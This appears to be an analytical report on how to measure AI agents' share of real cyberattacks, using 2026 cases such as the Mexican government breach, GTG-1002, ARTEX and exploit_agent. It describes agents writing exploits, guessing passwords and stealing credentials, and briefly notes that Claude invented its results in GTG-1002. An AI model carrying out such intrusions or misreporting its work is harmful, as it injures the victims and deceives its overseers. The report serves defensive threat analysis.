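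Anthropic included indicators of compromise for several cases in its September 2026 report. These make it easier for outsiders to confirm that a campaign took place, but they do little to establish how much of the work was delegated to agents, because an address or a file fingerprint doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the commands. The report is also vaguer about the delegated share than the earlier one. In one case, criminals took over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that agents did "nearly all of the work" but gives no figure or method.

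Beaumont also argued that the report should change nothing for defenders, because existing detection would probably catch open-source tools. He may well be right, and Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary. His objection disputes the attack's novelty but not the delegated share, since agents can do most of the work in a campaign that uses only old techniques.

Missing evidence doesn't show that Anthropic made the campaign up. A company that invented an attack to advertise its model would have had little reason to add that the model made up its results. In November 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that AI agents could do such work at all, but that doubt became much harder to maintain a few months later.

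### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government bodies using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims. The stolen data included about 195 million taxpayer records and 220 million civil records, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026).

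Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, conducted the original investigation. It announced the breach in February 2026 and published detailed findings in April. Unit 42 cites its report as *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*, Gambit discovered the attack when it found the operator's conversations with Claude openly accessible online. Gambit also recovered material from the attacker's servers. In the 34 recorded sessions, the operator's 1,088 prompts led the AI to execute 5,317 commands.

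Gambit attributes about 75% of remote command execution to Claude Code. Unlike the GTG-1002 figure, this one has a stated unit and a record from which someone could count. But other sources have changed its meaning in repeating it. SOCRadar writes that Claude Code "generated" 75% of the activity, while The Straits Times says Claude both generated and executed about three-quarters of the commands. A command that Claude wrote and the operator pasted into a terminal would count under SOCRadar's wording but not under The Straits Times's. Expert Insights credits the 75% to "AI-assisted workflows", which could also include commands that the operator wrote with some help.

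The agents' share also depends on what is counted. If the 5,317 commands are the agents' 75%, the total was about 7,090, and the other 1,770 or so presumably came from the operator. The operator's prompts were also work, and counting each of the 1,088 prompts as one human action would lower the agents' share to about 65%. Neither figure includes the operator's preparation, which began in November 2025 with a project structure and prewritten prompts.

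The command count also leaves out nearly everything that GPT-4.1 did. A custom program collected data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and sent it to the model, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports. If an analyst needed half an hour for each report, that would be about 1,300 hours of work, or more than 30 working weeks. Measured in skilled-person hours, GPT-4.1's work might exceed much of what Claude did. But the program fixed the steps and GPT-4.1 only filled in the analysis, so it was not acting as an agent in this part of the campaign. The most informative approach is to exclude this work from the delegated share but report it alongside, because a reader who saw only the 75% would miss a large part of what AI did for the attacker.

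A single percentage for nine victims also leaves out large differences between them. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), citing Gambit's findings, reports that the operator hacked into several of the organisations manually. Claude may still have done most of the later work in those networks.

At the Monterrey water utility, Claude did a lot of work that failed. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes this part of the campaign and draws on over 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. After the operator got into the utility's office network, Claude recognised one server as a possible route to the systems that control water and drainage. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them in a large automated login attempt, but none worked. A result share should count Claude's discovery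 of the server, which was correct and useful, but not the login attempts.

Dragos calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion, which is consistent with Gambit's figure but doesn't verify it, and no second organisation seems to have recounted the commands. The evidence that the attack took place is still much stronger than for GTG-1002. While helping Gambit with the investigation, Dragos examined scripts that the attacker had used. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic looked into Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. However, SC Media notes that the tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Their denials matter mainly for the result share, because the attacker's records are better evidence of what Claude did than of what it achieved.

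Check Point Research's July 2026 report covers both campaigns, and The Straits Times gives a figure for each within a few paragraphs of each other. The figures are shares of different things, 75% of remote commands for the operator in Mexico and 80 to 90% of "tactical work" for the Chinese group. The Chinese group may have automated more of its work, but these figures can't be used to tell. Comparing the campaigns would require Anthropic to publish a count of commands for GTG-1002, including an estimate of those that people issued outside Claude.

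## Counting and classifying human interventions

The delegated share measures how people and agents divided the work, but not how closely the operator had to supervise. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, Claude Code ran most of the remote commands, but the operator still wrote roughly one prompt for every five commands it ran.

Only the operator's actions after launch count as human interventions, and it is best to count decisions rather than messages. Three messages in a row are one intervention if they express one decision and the agents did nothing between them. A single message that approves one step and forbids another counts as two interventions.

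### Rates and autonomous stretches

Suppose an operator launches agents against four companies at 20:00, steps in eight times, the last at 22:00, and then goes to bed. The agents finish at 06:00, having issued 2,000 commands.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventions per campaign | Count | 8 |
| Interventions per target | 8 ÷ 4 | 2 |
| Interventions per hour | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.8 |
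| Interventions per 100 agent actions | 8 ÷ 2,000 × 100 | 0.4 |
| Median autonomous stretch | Middle value of nine stretches | 15 minutes |

An autonomous stretch is the time, or the number of actions, between two interventions. If the launch and end of the campaign also count as limits, eight interventions create nine stretches. Here the first eight last 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and the last lasts eight hours. The median of 15 minutes describes the two hours in which the operator intervened fairly well, but the last stretch took up 80% of the campaign. Analysts should therefore report the longest stretch alongside the median.

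A long period without human intervention is evidence of autonomy only if the agents were working during it. If agents left alone from 22:00 to 06:00 had nothing left to try at 01:00 and waited for the operator, they worked alone for three hours, not eight. Analysts can detect this if the log records when the agents last acted before each intervention.

Counting interventions per 100 actions has a different weakness, which is that the rate falls whenever the agents get faster. At ARTEX's pace of 1,500 commands an hour, an operator who steps in six times an hour would make 0.4 interventions per 100 commands. At 300 commands an hour, the same amount of supervision would come to 2 per 100. The Mexican operator's prompts come to about 20 per 100 commands, but at least 34 of those prompts opened sessions, so they were launches rather than interventions.

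Missing intervention records make agents look more autonomous than they were. If an analyst sees only half of the interventions, every calculated intervention rate will be half the true rate, and the average stretch between interventions will appear roughly twice as long.

### Five kinds of intervention

The counts treat all interventions as equal, though the reasons for them differ a lot.

| Kind | Invented example | What a high number suggests |
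| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | The operator adds a fifth company | The operator wants particular victims |
| Approving a step | The operator lets the agents use a stolen password | The operator is cautious or distrusts the agents |
| Correcting a course | The operator sends the agents from an empty file server to the mail server | The agents choose badly |
| Rescuing a stuck agent | The operator supplies a login after every attempt has failed | The agents lack a skill or a piece of information |
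| Handling the proceeds | The operator decides which data to keep or sell | The operator keeps control of what the attack is for |

The choice of the first targets usually comes before launch, so it falls outside the count, and the log should record it separately.

Rescues and corrections matter most for estimating how far a system could run alone. Rescues show what the agents can't do, because without them the agents stay stuck. Approvals show how cautious the operator is, and the agents will carry on if the operator switches them off. Some approvals hide corrections, though. GTG-1002's operators had to check for invented results when they reviewed the agents' reports, so the log should include every case where an operator refuses or changes what the agents propose.

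A rescue can also matter far more to an attack than a count of interventions suggests. Help Net Security, quoting CrowdStrike, describes a Vapor Panda intrusion against a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the body's mail server, and the agent used the keys in it to read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network partly with another key, which the operator said came from a leak in May 2024. A log would show perhaps two interventions among a great many commands, but the agent might never have got in without the files, which someone had stolen years earlier. If the agent already had another promising route, the same help would count as a correction rather than a rescue. In both cases, the log should record what the operator supplied.

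### One target choice against fifty approvals

An operator who approves all fifty steps that the agents propose slows the campaign but does not change its course, whereas choosing a different target would change almost everything that follows.

Information theory offers a rough way to measure human interventions. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An operator who picks one company from 1,000 equally likely candidates provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the operator approves 98% of the agents' proposals, each answer provides only 0.14 bits on average, so fifty answers provide about 7 bits, less than the single choice of target.

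Bits measure how far the operator's choices narrow down what happens, not how much they matter to the outcome. One refusal among fifty might stop the agents from setting off an alarm and save the campaign. But a raw count badly distorts the comparison by giving the approvals fifty times the weight of the target choice.

Target choice is also among the decisions that attackers have been slowest to automate. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results. It warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it described.

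### GTG-1002's four to six decision points

The best-known count of human interventions is for the GTG-1002 campaign. AI News (2025) reported that humans intervened "at just four to six critical decision points per campaign" and credited the figure to Anthropic's forensic analysis. The figure comes from a short summary on Anthropic's website, which gives "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". It does not appear in Anthropic's full report. AI News omitted the word "perhaps", which was the only sign that the figure was a rough estimate.

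The summary doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at the number. The page evidently wasn't written with measurement in mind. A day later, Anthropic had to correct another figure on it from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The larger problem is that "campaign" is ambiguous. If it means the whole operation against roughly 30 targets, the operators made four to six critical decisions in total, or about 0.13 to 0.2 per target, and hardly supervised the attacks. If each target was a separate campaign, they made four to six critical decisions per target, or about 120 to 180 in total.

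The second reading is more plausible. Anthropic's full report uses "campaign" in both senses, but it states that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target" and that Claude kept a separate context for each active campaign. It also says that people chose the target and approved four later steps: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, access to especially sensitive systems, and the final selection of data to take. That makes five decisions for one target, which fits Anthropic's range of four to six. Four to six decisions for the entire operation would not have been enough to choose 30 targets one by one.

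The estimate of 120 to 180 decisions is probably too high, because most of the attacks failed before they reached the later decisions. If five targets went through all four to six decisions and the other 25 needed only two (choosing the target and approving the exploit), the total would be 70 to 80.

None of these totals is a full count of interventions. Choosing a target comes before the launch against it, so it shouldn't count as an intervention under the definition used here. "Critical" also excludes smaller acts, such as telling an agent to try again. The Mexican operator's prompts include such acts, so the ratio of the two figures would be weak evidence of which group supervised its agents more closely.

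### Autonomy levels

An analyst could grade the whole system instead of counting interventions, using the scale that Mayoral-Vilches adapted from SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation. At level 0, people work without tools. At level 1, they use tools but make every decision, and at level 2, a language model helps to plan while people carry out the work. A level 3 system can plan, scan and exploit in well-defined situations, while people handle the exceptions. A level 4 system can also mitigate the flaws it finds, still under human oversight. A level 5 system does everything in all conditions without human intervention, and Mayoral-Vilches thinks no such system exists.

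If a person can veto anything, even in a later review, he does not count the system as level 5. If it must wait for a human click, he puts it at level 3 at most. These rules help guard against exaggerated marketing claims, but they make the scale very coarse for attacks. GTG-1002's framework waited for approvals, so it can be at most level 3, and the same limit would apply to a framework that asked for approval before every command.

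The adaptation also lost the driving standard's useful category for full autonomy under limited conditions. A level 4 car needs no human driver within the conditions it was designed for, such as certain streets in good weather. An equivalent level for attacks would describe agents that need no help with one kind of task on one kind of target. Several of the 2026 cases appear to fit that description, but Mayoral-Vilches's level 4 requires human oversight, and his level 5 requires the system to handle everything.

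### Goal-specification granularity

Another approach looks at what the operator decided at launch. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) ask when a civilian who uses AI agents to attack an enemy's computers takes a direct part in hostilities, and so loses legal protection from attack. Their answer depends partly on how much of the operation the civilian decided and how much the agents decided later. They call this goal-specification granularity and divide it into five levels.

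| Level | The human fixes | The system chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fully specified | Target, method and steps | Nothing of substance |
| 2. Method-specified | Target and type of method | The exact technique |
| 3. Target-specified | Target | The method |
| 4. Scope-specified | A class or area of targets | Specific targets and methods |
| 5. Goal-specified | An objective | Targets, methods and execution |

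Unlike the autonomy levels, which describe the system, this scale describes the instructions, so the same agents can work at level 1 one day and level 5 the next. An analyst who has the operator's opening prompt and configuration files can assign a level without watching the attack.

The level still depends on what counts as a target. In one of the paper's scenarios, a volunteer hacker tells agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, and then does not intervene again. Saito and colleagues place this at level 5, but it closely resembles their own example for level 4, because the hacker has named the organisation and left only the choice of machines and methods to the agents. If a target is an organisation, the scenario could even be level 3. The analyst therefore has to use the same definition of a target throughout the log.

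Granularity does not capture anything that happens after launch, as Saito and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who states only an objective gets the same level whether they then correct the agents every two minutes or never intervene again. The levels are also ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and averaging them makes little sense.

Saito and colleagues suggest that companies that host agents could log the level for each deployment. They admit that this would miss attackers who run everything on their own machines, and that an attacker could disguise an open-ended goal by splitting it across several requests. For a past attack with good records, however, granularity and intervention counts complement each other, because granularity covers what the operator decided at launch and the counts cover what the operator decided afterwards.

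### Four exposed agent frameworks

The four frameworks that CrowdStrike found on open servers between May and August 2026 show why both measures are needed. A Russian-speaking group had built a seven-stage workflow that started with a single command, according to the Belarusian technology site kv.by. The group stole data about corporate customers from an American supplier of customer-management software and broke into a government domain in a country that CrowdStrike did not name.

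Counting one command for seven stages overstates the agents' autonomy, because the count leaves out decisions the group made before launch. The workflow left Claude Code broad freedom to choose its methods, but the group had already set the stages and their order. If they had typed the same instructions one stage at a time, the count would have been at least six higher, with no change in what the agents had to work out for themselves.

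A Spanish- and English-speaking attacker who targeted Argentine healthcare organisations also planned much of the attack in advance. The attacker's framework had two agents, a "Supervisor" that picked the next step from a prewritten plan and an "Executor" that carried it out. The Supervisor made choices that an operator might otherwise have made, so messages between agents replaced some human interventions. It is unclear how many organisations the attacker breached. kv.by writes that the attacker targeted at least 15, while Mynavi News reports that the attacker got into at least 15.

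A Chinese-speaking attacker ran two systems side by side. In one, Claude Code could work almost independently, and in the other, it divided tasks among several specialised agents. Mynavi News reports more than 20 targets and break-ins at government bodies in two countries. A single autonomy grade for this attacker would have to cover both systems, so it is better to keep a separate log for each.

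The least skilled of the four was an Indonesian operator who gave Claude Code 819 "skills", ready-made sets of instructions, mostly from public repositories. kv.by reports that he sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep trying to get past defences. These were unusual rescues because he seems to have contributed persistence rather than expertise. He still got into several Indonesian government domains and some private organisations.

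The Indonesian operator's case shows how little an intervention may demand. An attacker needs an expert at hand if a rescue takes rare knowledge, but nearly anyone, and maybe even a simple program, could give an instruction to keep going. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled attackers to become much more dangerous within a year. That forecast is easier to believe if most rescues are like the Indonesian operator's than if they are like that of Vapor Panda's operator, who supplied old keys.

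Fewer interventions don't imply a more skilled attacker either. All four groups found ways to run their campaigns unattended for relatively long periods, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. CrowdStrike's researchers considered the Chinese-speaking and the Spanish- and English-speaking groups the more sophisticated. The Russian-speaking group, which needed only one command to start its workflow, was among the less skilled, and perhaps delegated so much because it had less to contribute.

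### Unattended work in GTG-10007

The phrase "relatively long" is too vague to compare with anything, but Anthropic describes a case in which some agents ran unattended. The case involved a group of Chinese-speaking operators, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007. The group was probably based in Changsha, and at least two of its members were undergraduates. It targeted roughly fifty organisations and divided its work into several parallel streams, two of which continued while the operators running them were away.

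In the first, thirteen agents ran on a schedule and downloaded material from websites, including publicly accessible American military and government pages. A connected program summarised the material, scored it and sent digests to a portal. No person took part in the collection once it was running. Unattended collection is not new, since conventional programs have collected web pages on a schedule for decades, but summarising and scoring the pages is harder to do with fixed rules.

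The second stream looked for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. Agents examined the software, proposed weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the group's lab, then revised the code and tried again. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product. This work is much more demanding than collecting web pages, but it is also unusually easy to leave unattended, because a failed test in a lab alerts nobody and the agents can start again.

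GTG-10007's operators stepped into intrusions when the automated workflows had produced a way into a network, or when the group had got in through weak or stolen passwords. The workflows targeted organisations around the world, but the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. A median autonomous stretch for GTG-10007 as a whole would mix days of lab work with closely supervised break-ins, so an analyst should calculate separate medians for the lab work and the intrusions.

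### Google's findings on full autonomy

Google's threat intelligence group said in September 2026 that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. A fully autonomous pipeline is a chain of automated steps that runs without a person, with each step passing its results to the next.

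The same Google report described a campaign from the second quarter of 2026 that came fairly close to full autonomy. An attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used them to run several AI agents, which collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and changed network addresses "without manual intervention". The attacker had still gained access to the cloud systems and written the agents' instructions, so the campaign is consistent with Google's finding of no fully autonomous pipeline.

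ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that by November, Google had for the first time seen attackers let AI discover weaknesses and break in through them with no person taking part in those steps. Google based this on a framework called exploit_agent, which it found on a server left open to the Internet and which could call on several advanced models. Comparing the code before and after a patch can reveal the flaw the patch repairs, and exploit_agent automated that comparison and the steps that followed.

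The unattended work covered four steps:

- comparing the code of popular web applications before and after a patch
- finding the flaw that the patch had fixed
- writing an exploit for it
- running the exploit

This takes the attack as far as first access. It does not include choosing targets, moving through a network or using what was stolen. The victims' data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that a person chose the targets. The server held stolen data alongside separate scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden access points, and ETV Bharat does not report which tool obtained the data. A note on the server described exploit_agent as a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

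The change between September and November is real, but it may partly reflect what Google happened to find. Such a pipeline could have existed while it was "not yet observed", and one server left open by a careless operator was enough to change that finding. Google also used the announcement to promote a product that defends against automated attacks. Still, Google's claim about the four steps is quite specific, and considerably narrower than ETV Bharat's headline that agents launch attacks "With No Human Involvement".

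The campaign that Kaspersky described in the same month divided the work in almost the opposite way. People broke in by hand, and a language model directed most of the later work. An attack that combined the automated parts of both campaigns would run from a new patch to stolen data without human involvement, but neither attacker is known to have carried one out.

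## Measuring time to objective

An attack can move faster when it spends less time waiting for a person. The measured time to objective also depends on which events the analyst picks as the start and end, and changing either one can change the result from minutes to weeks.

In a hypothetical intrusion, a software maker discloses a flaw at 09:00 on Monday. An attacker starts scanning a company that uses the software at 15:00 on Tuesday, gets in through the flaw at 16:00, reaches a second machine at 16:30 and has administrator control by 20:00. At 04:00 on Wednesday, the attacker transfers the customer database out of the network.

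| Measure | Start | End | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure to exploitation | Disclosure of the flaw | First access through it | 31 hours |
| Breakout time | First access | Second machine | 30 minutes |
| Time to administrator control | First access | Administrator control | 4 hours |
| Time to data theft | First access | Data leaves the network | 12 hours |

Someone could also time the attack from disclosure to theft and get 43 hours. A company should look at the time from disclosure to exploitation when deciding how quickly to install patches, and at breakout time when deciding how quickly to isolate an infected computer.

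Some intrusions skip one of these events. In the first half of 2026, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group stole from online services that staff reach through a single login, so it may never have needed a second machine, in which case the attack had no breakout time.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from first access to lateral movement (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike reports that criminal groups' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds.

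CrowdStrike describes the average as "a 65% increase in speed from 2024". If speed rose by 65%, the time fell by 39%, from about 48 minutes to about 29. Reading the 65% as a cut in time would put the 2024 average at 83 minutes and greatly overstate how much attackers sped up.

The average can also be far from the typical time. Breakout times of 5, 10, 10, 20 and 100 minutes average 29 minutes, but four of the five are shorter than that. A median would be more useful, and it would help to know how many intrusions it is based on.

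Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. CrowdStrike credits AI with accelerating attacks, but its announcement gives no separate average for intrusions in which attackers used it. Attackers with a valid password can also move quickly without AI, and Salivio reports that the company also links the shorter times to attackers who move through trusted accounts and cloud services.

The 27-second record depends partly on how many intrusions CrowdStrike sees. If one intrusion in 1,000 breaks out within 30 seconds, a company that observes 100 intrusions has a 10% chance of seeing one, and a company that observes 5,000 has a 99% chance. A security company that gains customers will therefore tend to report new records even if attackers don't get faster.

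Breakout time is a poor benchmark for other kinds of speed. SANS, an American organisation that trains security staff, used it to claim that AI makes attackers 47 times faster. One of its examples was a commercial testing product that gained full privileges in about 60 seconds. For the human benchmark, SANS used 60 to 79 minutes, and the higher figure was CrowdStrike's 2023 average breakout time. But breakout time measures how long an intruder takes to move to a second machine, which is a different step from gaining privileges, and the product's result came from a test rather than a real intrusion.

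The arithmetic is also wrong. Dividing 60 to 79 minutes by 60 seconds gives ratios from 60 to 79, but SANS reports 120 to 158. It then says it halved those values to be conservative, which should give 60 to 79, not 47.

### From disclosure to exploitation

When researchers publish code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, attackers can adapt it. CrowdStrike reported in August that, for flaws with such proof-of-concept code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release.

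The 88% is a share of the flaws observed being exploited, not of all flaws. Suppose researchers publish code for 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 50 of them, 44 within 48 hours. Then 88% of the exploited flaws were exploited within 48 hours, but the chance that attackers would exploit any given flaw that quickly was only 4.4%.

A count that ends on 30 June also over-represents fast attacks. If code for exploiting a flaw came out on 27 June, the count can include an attack two days later but not one two weeks later. Following every flaw for the same period, say 90 days after its code appeared, would remove this bias.

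The release of code is easy to confuse with the disclosure of the flaw. CrowdStrike's announcement states in one place that Chinese-linked groups attack within 24 hours of the code's release, and in another that they attack within 24 hours of disclosure. If the code appears three days after disclosure, an attack one day later comes four days after disclosure.

Some attackers exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it, which gives a negative time. According to CrowdStrike's February 2026 announcement, this happened with 42% of vulnerabilities. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) gives 42% as the increase in exploitation of undisclosed flaws between 2024 and 2025. Both could be true, but the matching numbers suggest that someone confused a share with a growth rate. Either way, dropping the negative times or setting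 them to zero makes attackers look slower than they are.

These figures are weak evidence about AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CrowdStrike's researchers say the pattern predates the use of the most advanced models in vulnerability research. They expect these models to shorten the times further.

### Elapsed time and active time

Waiting can take up much of the time in an intrusion, as the attack on educational institutions that Kaspersky described in November shows. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source framework that connects a language model to a server for controlling infected machines. Help Net Security gives times for most of the stages.

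| Stage | Who acted | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance after the break-in | People | About a day |
| Pause | Nobody, as far as is known | Two weeks |
| Securing continued access and examining the first machine | AI agent | Two minutes |
| Mapping the network's domain | AI agent | About five hours |
| Gap | Unknown | A few days |
| Moving between machines, stealing passwords and exporting a database | AI agent | Under an hour |

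The agent's known work adds up to about six hours. Three to four days passed between its installation and the takeover of the domain administrators' accounts, so the agent was visibly active for 6 to 8% of that time. The share is under 2% if the time is counted from the break-in.

Nobody outside the group knows what the attackers did during the gaps. They may have been busy with other victims, or waiting to see whether anyone had noticed the break-in. The people who came back after two weeks may not have been the ones who broke in. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) reports that Kaspersky could not confirm that one operator controlled all the infrastructure.

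Elapsed time is the calendar time defenders had to notice the attack. Active time, the time someone or something spent working on the attack, is closer to operational capacity, because an attacker who is idle on one victim can work on another. This case could be reported as taking "under an hour" of active time or "18 days" of elapsed time, and a defender who planned around the first figure would overlook more than two weeks in which to find the intruders.

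An analyst can calculate active time by adding up the intervals between consecutive actions, leaving out any longer than a stated limit. The limit has to allow for a person's thinking time. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) describes Bitdefender's investigation of a ransomware attack on a group of British schools in September 2026. Some commands came 2 to 16 minutes apart, about the pace of a person who reads each result and decides what to do next. A 10-minute limit would leave out some of that thinking time, while a 30-minute limit would include it all. The log also needs to record when long scans end, or the analyst will mistake them for pauses.

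Other commands in the same attack came 40 to 101 seconds apart. When one failed, the attacker ran it again unchanged after 41 seconds, changed one part of it 49 seconds later, and replaced it with a command for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change, so Bitdefender concluded that an AI model was writing the retries while a person chose the tasks. A person who had prepared the commands in advance could have kept the same pace, but that seems less likely over a dozen retries.

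The school attack lasted at least nine days, from 10 to 19 September. It could have started earlier, since Bitdefender could not establish how the attackers first got in. On the last day, the attackers spread their access across the schools' linked networks in about three hours.

Confusing elapsed time with active time can also inflate a claimed speed-up. Unit 42 investigated a ransomware attack in which AI agents did in under ten hours what it estimated would normally take human operators around two weeks. If both figures are elapsed time, the agents were about 34 times as fast (336 hours against 10). If the people would have worked eight hours a day for ten days, the ratio of working time is only 8 (80 hours against 10). Even an eightfold speed-up would matter to a company without overnight security staff. The claim that the attack used advanced models came from the attacker, during ransom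 negotiations.

### Three fast attacks with different starts and ends

Google, Anthropic and the FBI each published a striking time in 2026. The three figures look alike, but they measure different things.

| Case | Start | End | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's credential campaign | Planning, or possibly the first break-in | Collection of thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Anthropic's GTG-50014 | One stolen developer token in hand | Full administrator control of a cloud environment | About 3 hours |
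| The FBI's ARTEX alert | "Initial targeting" | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in the fastest cases |

The start of Google's campaign is uncertain because accounts differ. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first includes the compromise of the first organisation's cloud systems in the six hours, but later counts only planning, building and running the campaign from those systems. If the second version is right, the first break-in could have taken weeks without changing the six-hour figure.

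GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. In one intrusion, they went from a single developer's token, a string that works like a password, to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. The three hours exclude the time they needed to get the token. One of the affiliates ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. An evaluator can reasonably leave such work out of the time for one victim because it supplied credentials for many intrusions, but the description of the starting event should state that the attackers already had a way in.

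In an alert issued on 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX "can accelerate intrusions from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this figure describes the fastest cases, not an average. More than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were reachable on the Internet in early November, so the fastest cases may have been picked from a great many attempts.

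"Initial targeting" could mean adding a company to a list or scanning it for the first time. Either way, targeting comes before first access, so the more useful figure, the time from first access to privileged access, must also have been under three hours. That is the closest match to GTG-50014, although privileged access can be less than full administrator control.

The alert also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the FBI drew on Microsoft's data for its figure, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) says that three weeks before the alert, Microsoft had reported multiple intrusions in which Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The two reports should therefore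 count as one observation.

Storm-0940 also sometimes had a head start. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links the group to an attack on ConnectWise, whose backup service had access to its customers' Microsoft accounts. If any of the fast intrusions were against those customers, the attackers may have held working credentials before the measured time began.

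Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes another ARTEX case with an even shorter time. In five minutes, an agent went from searching the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed credentials to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys. This time includes finding the credential and ends at data theft rather than administrator control. The agent had very little to break into because someone had left a working key in public.

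Times to data theft vary widely even among fast attacks. Security Magazine describes intruders who used credentials from a compromised cloud machine to find another key and then emptied a database within an hour. Storm-1175, a ransomware group, took up to 24 hours to get from first access to theft and encryption in its quicker attacks, according to IT Brief UK's *Microsoft warns of Storm-1175's rapid Medusa attacks* (2026). But those 24 hours also include the work of deploying ransomware.

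### Attempts that never succeed

These times all come from attacks that reached their goal. Suppose four of ten intrusions succeed, after 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours, and defenders stop the other six. The median time for the four successes is 2.5 hours, but the ten intrusions have no overall median because fewer than half succeed.

Cumulative incidence, the share of all attempts that have reached the goal by a given time, avoids this problem. In the example, it is 10% after one hour, 20% after two, 30% after three and 40% after five, and it stays at 40% after that. Medical researchers use the same measure when some patients die of another cause before the event under study can happen.

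Better defence can make attackers look faster if an analyst times only the successes. If defenders in the example learned to stop every intrusion after two and a half hours, the successes at three and five hours would disappear. The median time to success would fall from 2.5 hours to 1.5, even though attackers would succeed half as often. Cumulative incidence would show the improvement, because it would stop rising at 20%. CrowdStrike's average breakout time has the same weakness as the median, since it can include only intrusions in which the attacker broke out. Part of its fall could come from defenders catching more of the slow intrusions.

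The observer also has to distinguish intrusions that defenders stopped from those still running when the records end, because the running ones could still succeed. If two of the six intrusions counted as failures were still running, between 40% and 60% of the ten could eventually succeed.

Standard software for analysing waiting times often treats every unfinished case as if observers had lost track of it and it would have continued like the others. This can badly overstate an attacker's success. Suppose defenders stop six of ten intrusions in the first half hour, and the other four later succeed, all within five hours. The software would estimate a 100% chance of success within five hours, although only 40% of the intrusions succeeded.

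The only published time for Storm-0940 covers its successful attacks. The Vanguard USA reports that the group attacked hundreds of organisations and quotes Microsoft as saying that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". As an invented example, if the group had attacked 400 organisations and gained privileged access to eight of them within three hours, the cumulative incidence at three hours would be 2%. A security team would learn more from the real numbers than from "under three hours", because it needs the speed to decide how fast to respond and the share to estimate how likely it is to face such an attack.

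### Tempo and progress

Commands per hour measure tempo, not progress towards the objective. In The Vanguard USA, Meyers put the rate at up to 40 commands an hour by hand and more than 1,500 with ARTEX. The ratio of about 38 compares two peak rates, and it would measure the speed-up only if each of the agent's commands achieved as much as each of the person's.

Agents often need more commands than people to get the same result. Suppose an agent issues 1,500 commands an hour and one in 500 gives it access to a new account or machine, while a person issues 40 an hour and one in 20 does so. The agent gains access to three new accounts or machines an hour and the person to two. The agent therefore issues about 38 times as many commands but gains access only 1.5 times as fast.

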